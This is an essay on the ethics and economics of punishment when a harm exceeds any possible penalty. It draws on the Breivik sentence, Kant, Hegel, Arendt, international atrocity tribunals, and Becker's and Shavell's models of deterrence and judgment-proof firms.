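# Deterrence and retribution when harm exceeds any possible penalty, and what follows for technology developers

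## Punishment and harms too large to repay

Legal punishment is a burden that a state deliberately imposes on people it has convicted of crimes. Most thinking about it assumes that courts can fit the penalty to the wrong, with a short term for a theft and a long one for a killing. But some harms exceed any penalty a court could impose. On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a car bomb in Oslo's government district and then 69 more, most of them at a summer camp for young Labour Party supporters on the island of Utøya. In *Verdict and Sentence in the Anders Breivik Trial* (2012), the Oslo District Court's five judges unanimously sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, about 100 days for each of the 77 people he killed, with a minimum of ten years.

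The figure of 21 years is misleading, though. An ordinary Norwegian prison sentence ends on a fixed date, but when a term of preventive detention (*forvaring*) runs out, prosecutors may ask a court to extend it by up to five years if the prisoner is still dangerous. Courts may do this any number of times, as the 22 July Centre's *Punishment and the rule of law* explains. Appleton, Todd-Kvam and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution and Implementation of Norway's Ultimate Penalty*, therefore call preventive detention an informal life sentence. Norway abolished formal life sentences in 1981, when prisoners serving them spent an average of eleven or twelve years in prison.

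Breivik has twice applied for parole without success. In 2024, judges found that he still posed a substantial danger, according to Dagens' *Norway court to review Breivik parole bid*. RMF24's *Breivik wyjdzie na wolność?* reports that his third application will be heard in early 2027 at the soonest. Until his original term expires in 2032, he has to show that he is safe, and then the burden of proof shifts to prosecutors.

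The judges who sentenced Breivik first asked what an ordinary prison sentence would have been. They had no doubt that it would have been the maximum, 21 years, because he had spent years planning, attacked democratic institutions and shot young people face to face. They then asked whether 21 years would be enough to protect society, and decided that it would not. Breivik would be 53 on release, he still thought the killings were legitimate, and the democracy he wanted to abolish would still exist. Any time he serves beyond 21 years will therefore depend on a prediction of how dangerous he will be, and an equally dangerous man with a single victim could in principle be detained for as long.

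Norwegian lawmakers, by contrast, have mostly emphasized deterrence. In *An Outline of the New Norwegian Criminal Code*, Jacobsen and Sandvik (2015) report that the preparatory papers for the current code treat discouraging the general public from crime as the central idea of criminal law and give less weight to retribution. Guilt and proportionality (the requirement that a penalty fit the seriousness of the wrong) have still been fundamental to every Norwegian code.

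These answers would lead to different prison sentences. If the aim is to give Breivik what he deserves, 100 days per victim looks absurdly short. If the aim is safety, the right length depends on how he changes, and could be the rest of his life. If the aim is to discourage imitators, the number of people he killed matters only to the extent that it affects what would stop the next attacker.

### What counts as punishment

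Coverdale and Wringe's *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments* gives the stock philosophical definition of punishment as hard treatment that an appropriate authority inflicts on an offender in response to wrongdoing, and notes the complaint that this leaves out censure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes punishment as both intentionally burdensome and condemnatory. A tax takes people's money, but burdening them is not its purpose. A city may issue parking tickets to deter bad parking without condemning the driver.

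Compensation is measured by the victim's loss, and anyone can pay it. In the Breivik judgment, the court ordered no legal costs against him because he would never be able to pay them. The state scheme that compensates victims of violent crime was already claiming back what it had paid out, and those claims would far exceed any income he might have in detention. The Norwegian state could pay compensation in his place, but he would not be punished if someone else served his prison sentence.

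Regulation applies before anyone has done wrong. An inspector who demands a second safety valve or refuses a licence burdens the applicant without accusing it of anything. Revenge requires a wrong, but the avenger acts on his own behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), Robert Nozick held that revenge, unlike retribution, is personal. He thought the avenger takes pleasure in another's suffering, while someone who seeks retribution may feel nothing, or only pleasure at seeing justice done. On this view, a court can have reason to punish someone even if nobody hates him.

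The law handles these matters through criminal prosecutions, civil suits and regulatory fines. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes on behalf of the whole community, and a conviction brings condemnation as well as prison or a fine. In a civil case, the injured person decides whether to sue, and if she wins she receives damages, ordinarily up to the amount of her loss. An agency imposes a regulatory fine for breaking a rule, and the fine often carries little disgrace. After a single chemical leak, a prosecutor could charge the plant manager, the neighbours could sue over their ruined wells, and the inspectorate could fine the company for a missing alarm.

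Punitive damages are money that a civil court awards beyond compensation, to punish or to deter. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which concerned the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the U.S. Supreme Court limited a $2.5 billion punitive award to the amount of the compensatory damages.

### Retribution, deterrence and incapacitation

Retributivists justify punishment on the ground that the wrongdoer deserves it, whether or not it does any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on retributive justice gives the example of a judge about to sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to rape again and has enough money to need no other crime. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island, on condition that he report regularly to a prison and pose for videos in prison clothes, so that the public believes he is doing hard time. The public would be safe from him, and as long as the secret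 held, the videos would deter other would-be rapists. Many people still feel that he ought to get something worse, and retributivists claim to explain that feeling. They also hold that nobody may punish the innocent, or punish the guilty more than they deserve.

The word itself comes from a Latin verb for giving back. The anthropologist Didier Fassin traces its root to payments between tribes: when members of one harmed members of another, they paid compensation to keep the peace. People still talk of an offender paying his debt to society, although it is hard to see what his fellow citizens receive when he suffers. The modern theory has moved from repayment to desert, and with very large harms the difference matters a good deal. As repayment, any sentence for 77 killings is a failure. As desert, it is at least an open question whether a man can get what he deserves without undergoing anything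 equal to what he did. (Hannah Arendt, writing of the Nazi leaders, thought their crimes lay beyond any punishment the law could offer.)

Deterrence justifies punishment on the ground that the threat of it discourages future wrongs. Punishment may discourage the offender, who now knows what prison is like, or anyone else who hears of the sentence, and it may deter one without deterring the other. The Oslo judges thought it improbable that the passage of time alone would make Breivik less likely to kill again, which leaves open whether his sentence might deter someone planning a similar attack.

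Deterrence is one of several views that judge punishment by its results. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that a state should use it only so far as it promises to prevent some greater evil. A penalty is then justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting the burden on prisoners, their families and taxpayers, and if no milder measure would work as well. By that standard, the island and its fake videos have considerable advantages.

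Incapacitation removes an offender's ability to do the harm again, by locking him up, taking away his licence or killing him. It works without sending a message or changing his attitude. Some philosophers doubt that it is a punitive aim, since the same reasoning would apply to a dangerous person who had done nothing wrong. Norwegian lawmakers have been undecided about this. Appleton and colleagues write that when the present form of *forvaring* came into force in 2002, the law labelled it both a criminal punishment and a "special criminal reaction", the category for measures that protect society. Since 2006 it has been classed only as a punishment. The official guidelines still give its main purpose as protecting society, and they also call for prison staff to help inmates change. Theorists often list such reform as a further aim, though it has the same effect on public safety as incapacitation,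 because the prisoner no longer does the harm.

People can use different principles to answer different questions about punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish at all from the questions of whom it may punish and how much. Someone can believe that prisons exist to deter crime and also that only the guilty may be imprisoned, for no longer than they deserve. When a harm is enormous, the hardest question is how much to punish. If an organisation caused the harm, deciding whom to punish is nearly as hard.

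### Why harm can exceed every penalty

The penalty ceiling is the heaviest penalty that anyone can impose, given morality, law and what the offender has to lose. It has at least three sources, though discussions of terrible crimes often treat it as a single obstacle. A remedy for one source may not affect the others.

Decent societies refuse to use some punishments. Norway had the physical means to do far worse to Breivik than it did. Shortly after the attacks, the Law Library of Congress' *Norwegian Criminal Law and the July 22, 2011, Massacre* (2011) noted that the maximum sentence was 21 years for terrorist crimes and 30 for crimes against humanity. Even 30 years would have been about 142 days per victim, which hardly repays the harm. Torture might come closer to matching what he did, but a decent state rules it out even for him.

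Under a ceiling of this kind, a court that would already give the maximum sentence for the eight deaths in Oslo cannot add to it for the 69 on Utøya. But the people who chose the ceiling can debate and change it. Since 2015 Norwegian courts have been able to set an initial term of up to 30 years' detention for certain grave offences, though the change came too late to apply to Breivik. Voters may instead decide to accept that the punishment falls short, for the sake of the kind of state they want.

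An offender also has only one life and finite assets. Even a government with no scruples could execute a mass murderer only once. Or suppose a company worth $50 million runs a plant whose explosion does $5 billion of damage. Whether Parliament sets the fine at $5 billion or $500 billion, the company can pay only $50 million before it closes. It is judgment-proof for the rest, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could order.

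Raising the maximum achieves nothing here, though it was at least a meaningful option in Norway. The money has to come from somewhere else, such as insurance the company bought beforehand, a richer parent company, or the owners. Limited liability usually protects the owners, who can lose only what they invested. An investor who put in $1 million loses only that $1 million however great the damage, and the victims or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss.

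Finally, a disaster may leave no court and no surviving victims. Mass atrocities are a partial example, because the people who commit them often control the local courts. *The Need for a Robust and Consistent Theory of International Punishment*, by Geneuss and Jeßberger, introduces a volume on why international judges punish such crimes. In that volume, Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, a former president of the International Criminal Court, argues that the main obstacle to deterring perpetrators is that so many escape trial. After an atrocity, outsiders can sometimes set up a court, as the Allies did at Nuremberg.

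If a laboratory released a pathogen that killed most people on earth and brought down every government, there would be no outsiders. Insurance and unlimited shareholder liability would be useless, because both require a claimant and a judge after the event. A penalty could have an effect only if someone imposed it earlier, for running the risk, while the laboratory and its inspectors still existed.

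Breivik's case is easy in one respect, because he planned the killings himself and meant to commit them. Large harms are often caused by many people. Geneuss and Jeßberger point out that international crimes are collective, with masterminds who may never touch a weapon and followers who do the killing, and they ask how far philosophers' theories about ordinary crime apply to them. Another contributor, Mordechai Kremnitzer, warns of a tendency to overpunish the followers and underpunish the leaders.

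A company that builds a dangerous technology raises a similar problem, even if nobody there wants anyone to die. Engineers, managers, directors and investors may each have contributed to the danger, and each may have far less to lose than the public does. If the wrongdoers cannot make up for the harm, what should determine the penalty, and who should bear it?

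## The case for retribution when no penalty matches the crime

Retributivists have to base the penalty on the wrong committed, so enormous harms are more awkward for them than for anyone else. They have to explain what penalty an offender with 77 victims, or a million, deserves, and whether a court that cannot impose that penalty should impose a smaller one.

### Equality in kind and in value

Kant gives the strictest answer in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an English edition of the legal part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, never merely as a means to benefit him or others. He imagined doctors proposing to spare a condemned prisoner if he agreed to dangerous experiments and survived. The doctors might learn something valuable, but Kant thought a court should reject the proposal with scorn, because justice is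 no longer justice if it can be traded for a benefit.

Kant set the amount of punishment by the law of retaliation (*jus talionis*), under which any undeserved evil you do to another, you do to yourself. He did not apply it literally. A rich man who slanders someone might not notice a fine, so the court should wound his pride as he wounded his victim's, by making him apologise and perhaps kiss the victim's hand. A thief makes everyone's property insecure, so he forfeits all security in his own. He can then own nothing, and since the state need not feed him for free, he has to earn his keep by convict labour, possibly for life.

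Kant thought execution was the only fitting penalty for murder, because he saw no likeness between death and even the most painful life, but he held that the executioner must not torment or degrade the prisoner. If the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, Kant thought they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison. If they didn't, they would share in the guilt of the murder, even though they had no society left to protect. According to *Kant's Theory of Criminal Law and the jus talionis* (2013), this looked to his contemporaries like a relapse into theology.

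Kant also saw that a court cannot return some crimes in kind without committing an outrage of its own. He gave rape as one example and proposed castration instead. Hardly anyone would now accept that substitute, but his general idea was that a penalty should follow the spirit of retaliation when it cannot copy the crime. This helps when the obstacle is the kind of crime, but not much when the crime is too big. Kant discusses a murder with many perpetrators, but he does not discuss how to punish one person for many murders when his rule already requires execution for the first.

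In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), G. W. F. Hegel treats a crime as a denial of right that stands unless punishment cancels it. He argues in section 101 that the punishment must equal the crime in value but need not copy its specific character. Hegel thought it easy to make an eye for an eye look absurd, since the offender may have only one eye. A year in prison does not resemble a burglary, but people can compare their value, as they compare a horse with a sum of money. He also admitted that reason cannot settle whether an offender deserves forty lashes or thirty-nine.

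Matching punishment to crime by value seems to work better for very large harms than matching by likeness, because value has no upper limit. But for murder, Hegel returned to Kant's position. He thought that a life is the whole of a person's existence, so only another life can equal it. On this view, no penalty can match the killing of even two people, because the killer has only one life to lose.

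The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reads the rule more loosely in his article *Lex Talionis* (1992), where he argues that it requires only that a punishment share some of the features that made the offence wrong. How closely the punishment must resemble the crime depends on how abstractly we describe those features. If we describe a kidnapper's crime as locking a woman in a cellar, a matching punishment seems to require a cellar, but if we describe it as taking away her control over her own life, an ordinary prison is enough. Long imprisonment likewise takes from a murderer much of the life he could have led, which is part of what he took from his victims. Waldron's reading explains why prison can be a fitting kind of penalty for killing 77 people, but it leaves open how long a sentence would be enough.

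### Ranking crimes when the scale runs out

In *Censure and Sanctions* (1993), Andrew von Hirsch distinguished two kinds of proportionality in punishment. *Ordinal* proportionality requires equally severe penalties for equally serious crimes and heavier penalties for worse ones, with gaps between penalties that reflect the gaps in seriousness. *Cardinal* proportionality concerns the severity of the whole scale. Two countries could rank every crime identically while one gives murderers 15 years and the other gives them 40. Von Hirsch thought that what offenders deserve guides the ranking fairly firmly but sets only loose limits on overall severity, for example by ruling out years in prison for a petty theft.

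This weakens the complaint that Breivik's 21 years were absurdly short. A foreigner who compares them with a life sentence in Texas is comparing the upper ends of two sentencing scales, and retributivists have no formula for saying which is right. They can still fairly demand that Breivik be punished more than people who did less.

The penalty ceiling makes that demand hard to meet too. Suppose a country's maximum sentence is 30 years, and its courts already impose it for a single planned murder. A man who murders ten people and a man who murders a million would both get 30 years, because victims after the first add nothing to the sentence. That works out to three years per victim for the first man and about 16 minutes per victim for the second.

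Legislators could make room for longer sentences for worse crimes by lowering the sentences beneath the maximum. They might set six years for one murder and add four years each time the number of victims grows tenfold, so that ten murders bring ten years, a thousand bring 18 and a million bring the full 30. This ranks the crimes correctly, but many people would find six years for a murder outrageous. The gaps between sentences are also wrong, because going from one victim to ten adds as much prison time as going from 100,000 to a million. And a man who killed ten million people would still get the same 30 years as one who killed a million.

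A retributivist could reply that what an offender deserves levels off as the harm grows, since someone willing to murder a thousand strangers may be hardly less wicked than someone willing to murder a million. This assumes that desert depends on the offender's will rather than the damage he does, which is disputed. Even if that assumption is right, it seems hard to believe that a second murder adds nothing to what he deserves.

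### Arendt and Jaspers on crimes beyond the law

On 17 August 1946, during the main Nuremberg trial, Hannah Arendt wrote to her former teacher Karl Jaspers about his book *The Question of German Guilt*. She doubted that he should call Nazi policy a crime, because these deeds "explode the limits" of law and no punishment was severe enough for them. Hanging Hermann Göring might well be essential, she wrote, but it was totally inadequate, and she thought this was why the defendants were so smug.

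Kant considered a group of Jacobite rebels, some of whom had acted out of loyalty to the House of Stuart and others for private gain. He thought that, given a choice between death and penal servitude for life, the honourable men would choose death and the knaves would choose servitude. Death is therefore a milder penalty for the honourable men than for the knaves. By the same reasoning, a fanatic who values his cause above his life may lose rather little by being executed, which might explain any smugness he shows.

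Jaspers replied that October. In letters to the *New York Review of Books* about the exchange, Hermele and Benhabib describe his worry that if ordinary moral and legal categories no longer applied to the Nazis' deeds, the deeds would take on a "satanic greatness". He wanted people to see the deeds as banal, and wrote that bacteria can cause epidemics that destroy whole peoples but are still only bacteria.

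I think Jaspers had the better of this argument as far as punishment is concerned, although Arendt had described the difficulty accurately.

 If a crime could become too large to punish, a man could escape punishment by killing enough people.

Arendt later wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish, and cannot punish what has turned out to be unforgivable. On her view, forgiveness and punishment can each end a wrong that might otherwise go on producing consequences forever, but neither can do so after the worst crimes. A retributivist can accept this claim about what punishment can achieve and still argue that Göring deserved to hang, even if hanging him would not have ended the consequences of his crimes.

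*Hannah Arendt as a Theorist of International Criminal Law* (Luban, 2011) recounts the letters that Hannah Arendt and her friend Karl Jaspers exchanged in December 1960, after Israeli agents had captured Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. By then the two had nearly swapped positions. Jaspers now wanted an inquiry to establish the facts instead of a trial. Arendt still thought that legal terms could not adequately represent what Eichmann had done, but she replied that legal tools were the only ones available.

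Hannah Arendt supported Adolf Eichmann's death sentence, but her reason had little to do with matching the penalty to his crimes. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she composed the speech she thought the judges should have made. In it, she argued that because Eichmann had served a policy of denying the Jews and other peoples a place on the earth, nobody could be expected to want him on it. She called this "the only reason" he must hang. The argument does not depend on the number of victims, since it would apply equally to an official whose extermination programme had failed early. But it supports removing Eichmann from the human community more clearly than it supports killing him, and permanent imprisonment might have been enough to remove him.

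Elsewhere in the book, Arendt came closer to Kant. She called it barbaric to believe that a great crime offends nature and that only retribution can restore the harmony, but then said these beliefs were the supreme justification for sentencing Eichmann to death. Luban finds a "striking ambivalence" here and traces it to a problem about culpability, meaning how blameworthy a person is given what he intended, knew or ignored. Arendt believed that Eichmann could hardly know or feel that he was doing wrong, because he lived under a regime that had made murder a duty. She wanted to base his guilt on something other than awareness that he was doing wrong, but Luban thinks she never satisfactorily explained what.

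### The duty to impose an inadequate penalty

Most retributivists would say that when a court cannot punish an offender as much as he deserves, it should still punish him as much as it decently can. In the same way, a bankrupt who owes $100 and has only $10 still has to hand over the $10.

*Crime Beyond Punishment* (Dannenbaum, 2009) disputes this for atrocities that states commit against their own citizens. It uses J. L. Mackie's distinction between positive retributivism, which treats a past wrong as in itself a reason to punish, and permissive retributivism, which treats it only as giving us the right to punish. Kant's and Hegel's theories require the positive kind. But Dannenbaum argues that if the point of punishment is to restore a balance, there can be no duty to punish where no punishment would restore it. He thinks milder theories, which require only a "fitting" penalty, face the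 same problem, because no penalty fits the organiser of a genocide. Desert then gives us only a right to punish, and whether we should use it depends on the consequences.

Dannenbaum's argument is strong against anyone who believes in an exact balance, but weaker against people who think it is better to come closer to what someone deserves. If a rapist deserves ten years and the prisons have room to hold him for only six, few would conclude that the judge may as well release him. Dannenbaum considers the reply that courts should punish to the limited extent they can, and objects that it rests on bare intuition. The belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer also rests on bare intuition, so someone who holds that belief has little reason to give up on partial punishment.

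Retributivists who hold a fair play theory, such as Michael Davis, argue that a lawbreaker takes an unfair advantage over everyone who accepts the burden of obeying the law, and that punishment takes the advantage back. The penalty depends on the size of the advantage, not the harm, so it can be proportionate even when no penalty could match the harm. Dannenbaum rejects this theory for state atrocities because a government that murders its citizens has destroyed the system of cooperation that it would have to exploit to gain an unfair advantage. The theory better fits a company that operates under a working legal system. If the company saves $2 million by leaving out a safety valve that its competitors install, a court can take back that $2 million even if the resulting explosion kills people and does $5 billion of damage. But the company would owe the same amount if the plant never exploded,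 and many retributivists would think that the penalty failed to account for the deaths.

Others defend the maximum sentence as a way to rank crimes. An examiner gives her best student the top grade even if the student could have answered far harder questions, and nobody thinks the grade unjust. In the same way, a court that imposes its heaviest penalty ranks a crime among the worst. This works only if judges reserve the maximum for such crimes, because a penalty imposed for every planned murder would not distinguish a man who killed one person from a man who killed 77.

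The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this idea a fuller basis in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). He argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty because it expresses a community's resentment and disapproval. A state can also punish its own officials to disavow what they did. On an expressive theory, a sentence can convey condemnation without equaling the harm. The Oslo judges could describe all 77 killings in their judgment, even though the law limited the sentence they could impose.

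Robert Sloane applied the idea to international courts in *The Expressive Capacity of International Punishment* (2007). He thought that aims borrowed from national criminal law suit these courts poorly, and that the courts do better to express the world's condemnation of the worst crimes. They try few people and may not deter anyone, but even one trial can put that condemnation on record.

Feinberg himself saw a difficulty with this defence, which is that a community could express condemnation in a solemn public ritual without imprisoning anyone. Dannenbaum makes a practical version of the same point when he favours truth commissions, which hear victims at length and can shame far more people than any court can convict. A defender of prison can answer that people would not believe a state that condemned a massacre and then let its organiser go free. This seems right, but it makes the required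 sentence depend on the sentences a country usually imposes. deGuzman reports in *Harsh Justice for International Crimes?* that Norwegians, including families of Breivik's victims, were generally satisfied with his 21 years. The same sentence might have been an insult in a country that gives armed robbers 40 years.

### Sentences for mass atrocity

Since the 1990s, international courts have had to turn these arguments into prison sentences. Drumbl (2005), in *Collective Violence and Individual Punishment*, thinks the results undermine the theory. Lawyers describe genocide as a crime against all humanity, different in nature from ordinary murder, but courts punish it with ordinary imprisonment. He complains that the enemy of humankind gets the same kind of treatment as "a car thief, armed robber, or cop killer". Courts also blame a few selected individuals for violence that involved whole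 societies.

Kremnitzer (2020), in *An Argument for Retributivism in International Criminal Law*, argues that only retribution morally justifies punishment, because it respects the offender's human dignity. He wants desert to determine how courts divide punishment between leaders and followers, though he does not reject deterrence. The "small fish" he wants to protect include child soldiers and the *Kapos*, prisoners whom the Nazis forced to supervise other prisoners. He proposes a principle of "conservation of criminal energy", under which whatever guilt a coerced follower lacks counts as an aggravating circumstance against the leader who used him.

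Kremnitzer's principle answers part of Drumbl's criticism because it gives courts a reason to concentrate on leaders. But the leader of a genocide will usually face the maximum penalty even before a court adds other people's guilt to his own. In practice, the principle can therefore do more to reduce followers' sentences than to increase leaders' sentences, and the reduction may be its more useful effect.

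Events after the Rwandan genocide of 1994 show what he is worried about. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda could impose nothing heavier than life imprisonment, while Rwanda's own courts could impose death. In April 1998, Rwanda executed 22 people for their part in the genocide. Théoneste Bagosora, the army colonel whom international prosecutors described as its mastermind, received a life sentence in 2008, which appeal judges reduced to 35 years. (Rwanda abolished the death penalty in 2007.)

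Rwanda also had far more suspects than it could try. Dannenbaum reports that by 2000 the country's courts had reached 2,500 verdicts in three years, and 125,000 suspects were still in prison. At that pace, trying them would have taken about 150 years. Dannenbaum concludes that retributivists cannot justify a system of trials after an atrocity, because desert requires even-handedness and nobody can punish all the guilty. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already called it "preposterous" to suggest that one man should escape because others had.

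Even Kant, who wanted every accomplice to a murder executed, accepted that a state may sometimes give murderers less than they deserve. If there were so many accomplices that executing them all would soon leave the state without subjects, the sovereign could choose a lesser penalty, such as deportation. Kant insisted that this was an act of mercy in an emergency and not a rule of law.

International courts have not generally punished more severely than national ones. The Yugoslavia tribunal mostly imposed fixed terms, often of ten to twenty years, though it sentenced some leaders to life. The Rwanda tribunal imposed life sentences much more often. The first person convicted by the International Criminal Court was Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader who had recruited hundreds of children as soldiers. Prosecutors asked for 30 years, the longest fixed term available, and proposed 24 years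 as the starting point for every crime the court tries. That would have left only six years, or a life sentence, to distinguish Lubanga's crimes from genocide. The judges gave him 14 years, and the appeal judges upheld the sentence in 2014.

Whether Lubanga's 14-year sentence seems short depends on the country used for comparison. DeGuzman notes that sentences in the United States are about five to ten times as long as French sentences for similar crimes, and that many European countries have maximum terms of ten to fifteen years. People from different countries could therefore agree about what Lubanga did but disagree about whether his sentence was short. The severity of a sentence also depends on prison conditions, which range from humane to very harsh because international courts have no long-term prisons of their own and send convicts to countries that volunteer to take them.

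Sullo (2017), in *Punishing Mass Atrocities*, compares the official aims of punishment with the sentences that national, international and "neo-traditional" courts passed after the Rwandan genocide. He argues that punishment should take account of local culture and the causes of the violence. DeGuzman instead wants international courts to develop worldwide standards and lean towards leniency. She thinks talk of monsters and unparalleled evil makes judges more likely to punish minor participants too heavily, and that no theory of punishment can explain how many years someone deserves for genocide.

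Her criticism applies to the absolute level of punishment, where von Hirsch had already largely conceded the point. Retributivists can still insist that a court convict only the guilty and punish the organiser more severely than the conscript. But to set the number of years, they have to rely on what a particular community considers a heavy sentence.

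## The case for deterrence and the limits of what an offender can lose

Someone who punishes in order to deter chooses a penalty heavy enough that the threat of it would have stopped the offender, or would stop the next person in his position. The penalty need not reflect what the offender deserves or equal the harm. If inspectors are certain to notice a missing $2 million safety valve, a $3 million fine is enough to make a company install one, however much damage an explosion would do. Very large harms are therefore less of a problem for deterrence than for retribution, at least until the necessary threat exceeds what the offender has to lose.

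### Beccaria and Bentham on how much to punish

Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that deterrence is the only purpose of punishment. The book concludes that a punishment is an act of violence against a citizen unless it is public, prompt, necessary, proportionate to the crime, laid down by law and the smallest possible in the circumstances (quoted in Harcourt, 2013, *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments*). Beccaria also thought that the certainty of punishment prevents more crime than its severity, because people can still hope to escape a terrible penalty.

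In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham gave legislators four aims for punishment, in order of priority. First, they should prevent every offence worth preventing. Second, if a man is going to offend anyway, they should get him to choose a less harmful offence. Third, they should get him to do no more damage than his purpose requires. Fourth, they should keep both the expense and the offender's suffering as low as possible while doing all this.

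Thirteen rules follow from these aims. The most important is that the punishment must outweigh the offender's profit, since otherwise he will commit the crime anyway and the punishment will be wasted. Bentham thought a penalty set too low out of kindness was cruel to everyone, because the public gets no protection and the offender suffers for nothing. The profit from a crime is usually immediate and certain while the punishment is neither, so legislators have to make the punishment more severe to compensate. If the offence is probably a habit, as with counterfeiting coins, the penalty should also outweigh the profit from earlier undetected offences.

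Bentham wanted the mildest penalty that works, so his rules also set an upper limit. If 21 years in prison would deter as many future killers as 40 years would, the extra 19 years are pointless, however many people the prisoner killed. A greater harm can justify a harsher penalty, but only if the harsher penalty is more likely to prevent such harm.

Critics objected that angry or desperate people do not calculate. Bentham replied that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and that people calculate most carefully about money. How far real offenders respond to heavier sentences is an empirical question, but Bentham's reply is more plausible for a company choosing a safety system than for a man in a bar fight.

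### The harm divided by the chance of detection

Economists paid little attention to the subject after Bentham until Gary Becker published an article in 1968, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects to do better from it than from any other use of his time and resources. He then looked for the combination of policing and punishment that would minimise society's total loss, which he wrote as

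L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The chance of conviction is p, and f is the penalty measured in money. The last term is the social cost of the punishments. For fines, b is about zero, because the money only changes hands. For prison, b is greater than one, because the prisoner loses his freedom and taxpayers also pay the guards.

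If the state could catch every offender at no cost, the best fine would equal the harm done by one more offence. People would then break the law only if they stood to gain more than the fine, which would cover the damage. When some offenders escape, the fine has to rise until the *expected* fine equals the harm. Friedman (1981) quotes Richard Posner's version of the rule, that the best penalty is the social cost of the act divided by the probability that the offender will have to pay. Suppose a factory's illegal dumping does $20,000 of damage and inspectors catch one dumper in four. The fine should be $80,000, because a one-in-four chance of paying $80,000 costs $20,000 on average.

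Friedman contrasts this with setting the penalty by the offender's gain, as in Bentham's first rule. The choice matters when obeying the law costs more than the harm. If legal disposal would cost the factory $50,000, it will dump its waste and risk the $80,000 fine. Becker would accept this because disposal costs more than the damage it prevents. To stop the dumping, the fine would have to exceed $200,000. With disasters, the harm is usually far greater than the gain, so prevention is the goal under both methods, and the smaller penalty based on the gain is enough to achieve it.

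In Becker's model, if offenders care only about the average penalty, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine, and save money on police without losing any deterrence. It could keep going until it caught almost nobody and imposed very large fines on the few it did catch. Becker gave reasons to stop earlier, including that juries may refuse to convict when penalties are extreme, and that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty.

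A more basic limit on deterrence is that fines cannot grow indefinitely. Suppose a chemical release does $100 billion of damage and investigators have a one-in-ten chance of tracing it. Dividing the damage by the chance of punishment gives a fine of $1 trillion, which hardly any company could pay. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the chance of punishment is zero and no penalty would be large enough.

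Becker acknowledged that fines alone cannot work when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he proposed adding prison terms or other punishments. These add to what a person can lose, up to the length of their life, but they do not help with a company, which an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor said has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked".

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

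The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 exactly as he would treat liability for $30,000. He loses everything in both cases, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful he is.

The same reasoning applies to much larger sums. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and would have to pay for any harm it caused. It could spend $500 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%.

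| | Everyone's losses | The company's own losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $100 million | $10 million |
| Saving | $900 million | $90 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $500 million | $500 million |
| Net result | $400 million better off | $410 million worse off |

The precaution is well worth its cost, but a company that looks only at its own money will skip it, even if its managers mean no harm and calculate correctly. The threat of liability would justify the expense only if the company were worth at least about $56 billion, since 0.9% of $56 billion is just over $500 million.

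Liability also does too little to deter companies from taking up dangerous activities in the first place. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. In the case above, suppose the project would earn the company $300 million before accident costs. Even with the precaution, the project would cost society $600 million, so nobody should build it. But the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it goes ahead without the precaution.

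Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes an injurer pay only if he took too little care, than under strict liability, which makes him pay however careful he was. Injurers gain more from taking care under a negligence rule because careful injurers owe nothing. In the example, the precaution would then save the company the full $100 million instead of $90 million, and a company worth $50 billion would have enough at stake to take it. The negligence rule would still do little to change the incentives of a company worth $10 billion.

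The company has little reason to buy insurance, even though an insurer could pay the victims and might insist on the precaution. If the insurer could verify the precaution, full cover would cost about $100 million at a fair price, bringing the company's total spending, including the precaution, to $600 million. Without insurance, it expects to lose only $100 million. Most of the policy's benefit would go to victims whom the company could never have paid. Shavell also warns that if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, insurance may make those customers less careful.

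Companies do have other reasons to avoid disasters. Managers may fear disgrace, and customers may leave. Bentham recognised such pressures and thought they could be very powerful, but he advised legislators to set the full punishment as if they did not exist, because nobody could measure them or depend on them. That advice is impossible to follow once the full punishment exceeds the company's assets. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure works better for accidents involving a company's products than for catastrophes outside that relationship. A company may also expect a government bailout, which limits its losses further. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

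### The deterrence trap

Shavell's company would certainly be held liable for the disaster but could not pay for it. Other offenders could pay but are never caught. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that scholars had used the same terms for both problems, and propose distinguishing the two. More detectives can help catch offenders who hide, but they do not increase the amount a poor offender can pay.

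The two problems can also combine, because a low chance of detection can raise the fine needed for deterrence above what even a fairly rich company can pay. The law professor John Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". His example in *No Soul to Damn* (1981) is a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $12.5 million to outweigh the gain, more than the company is worth.

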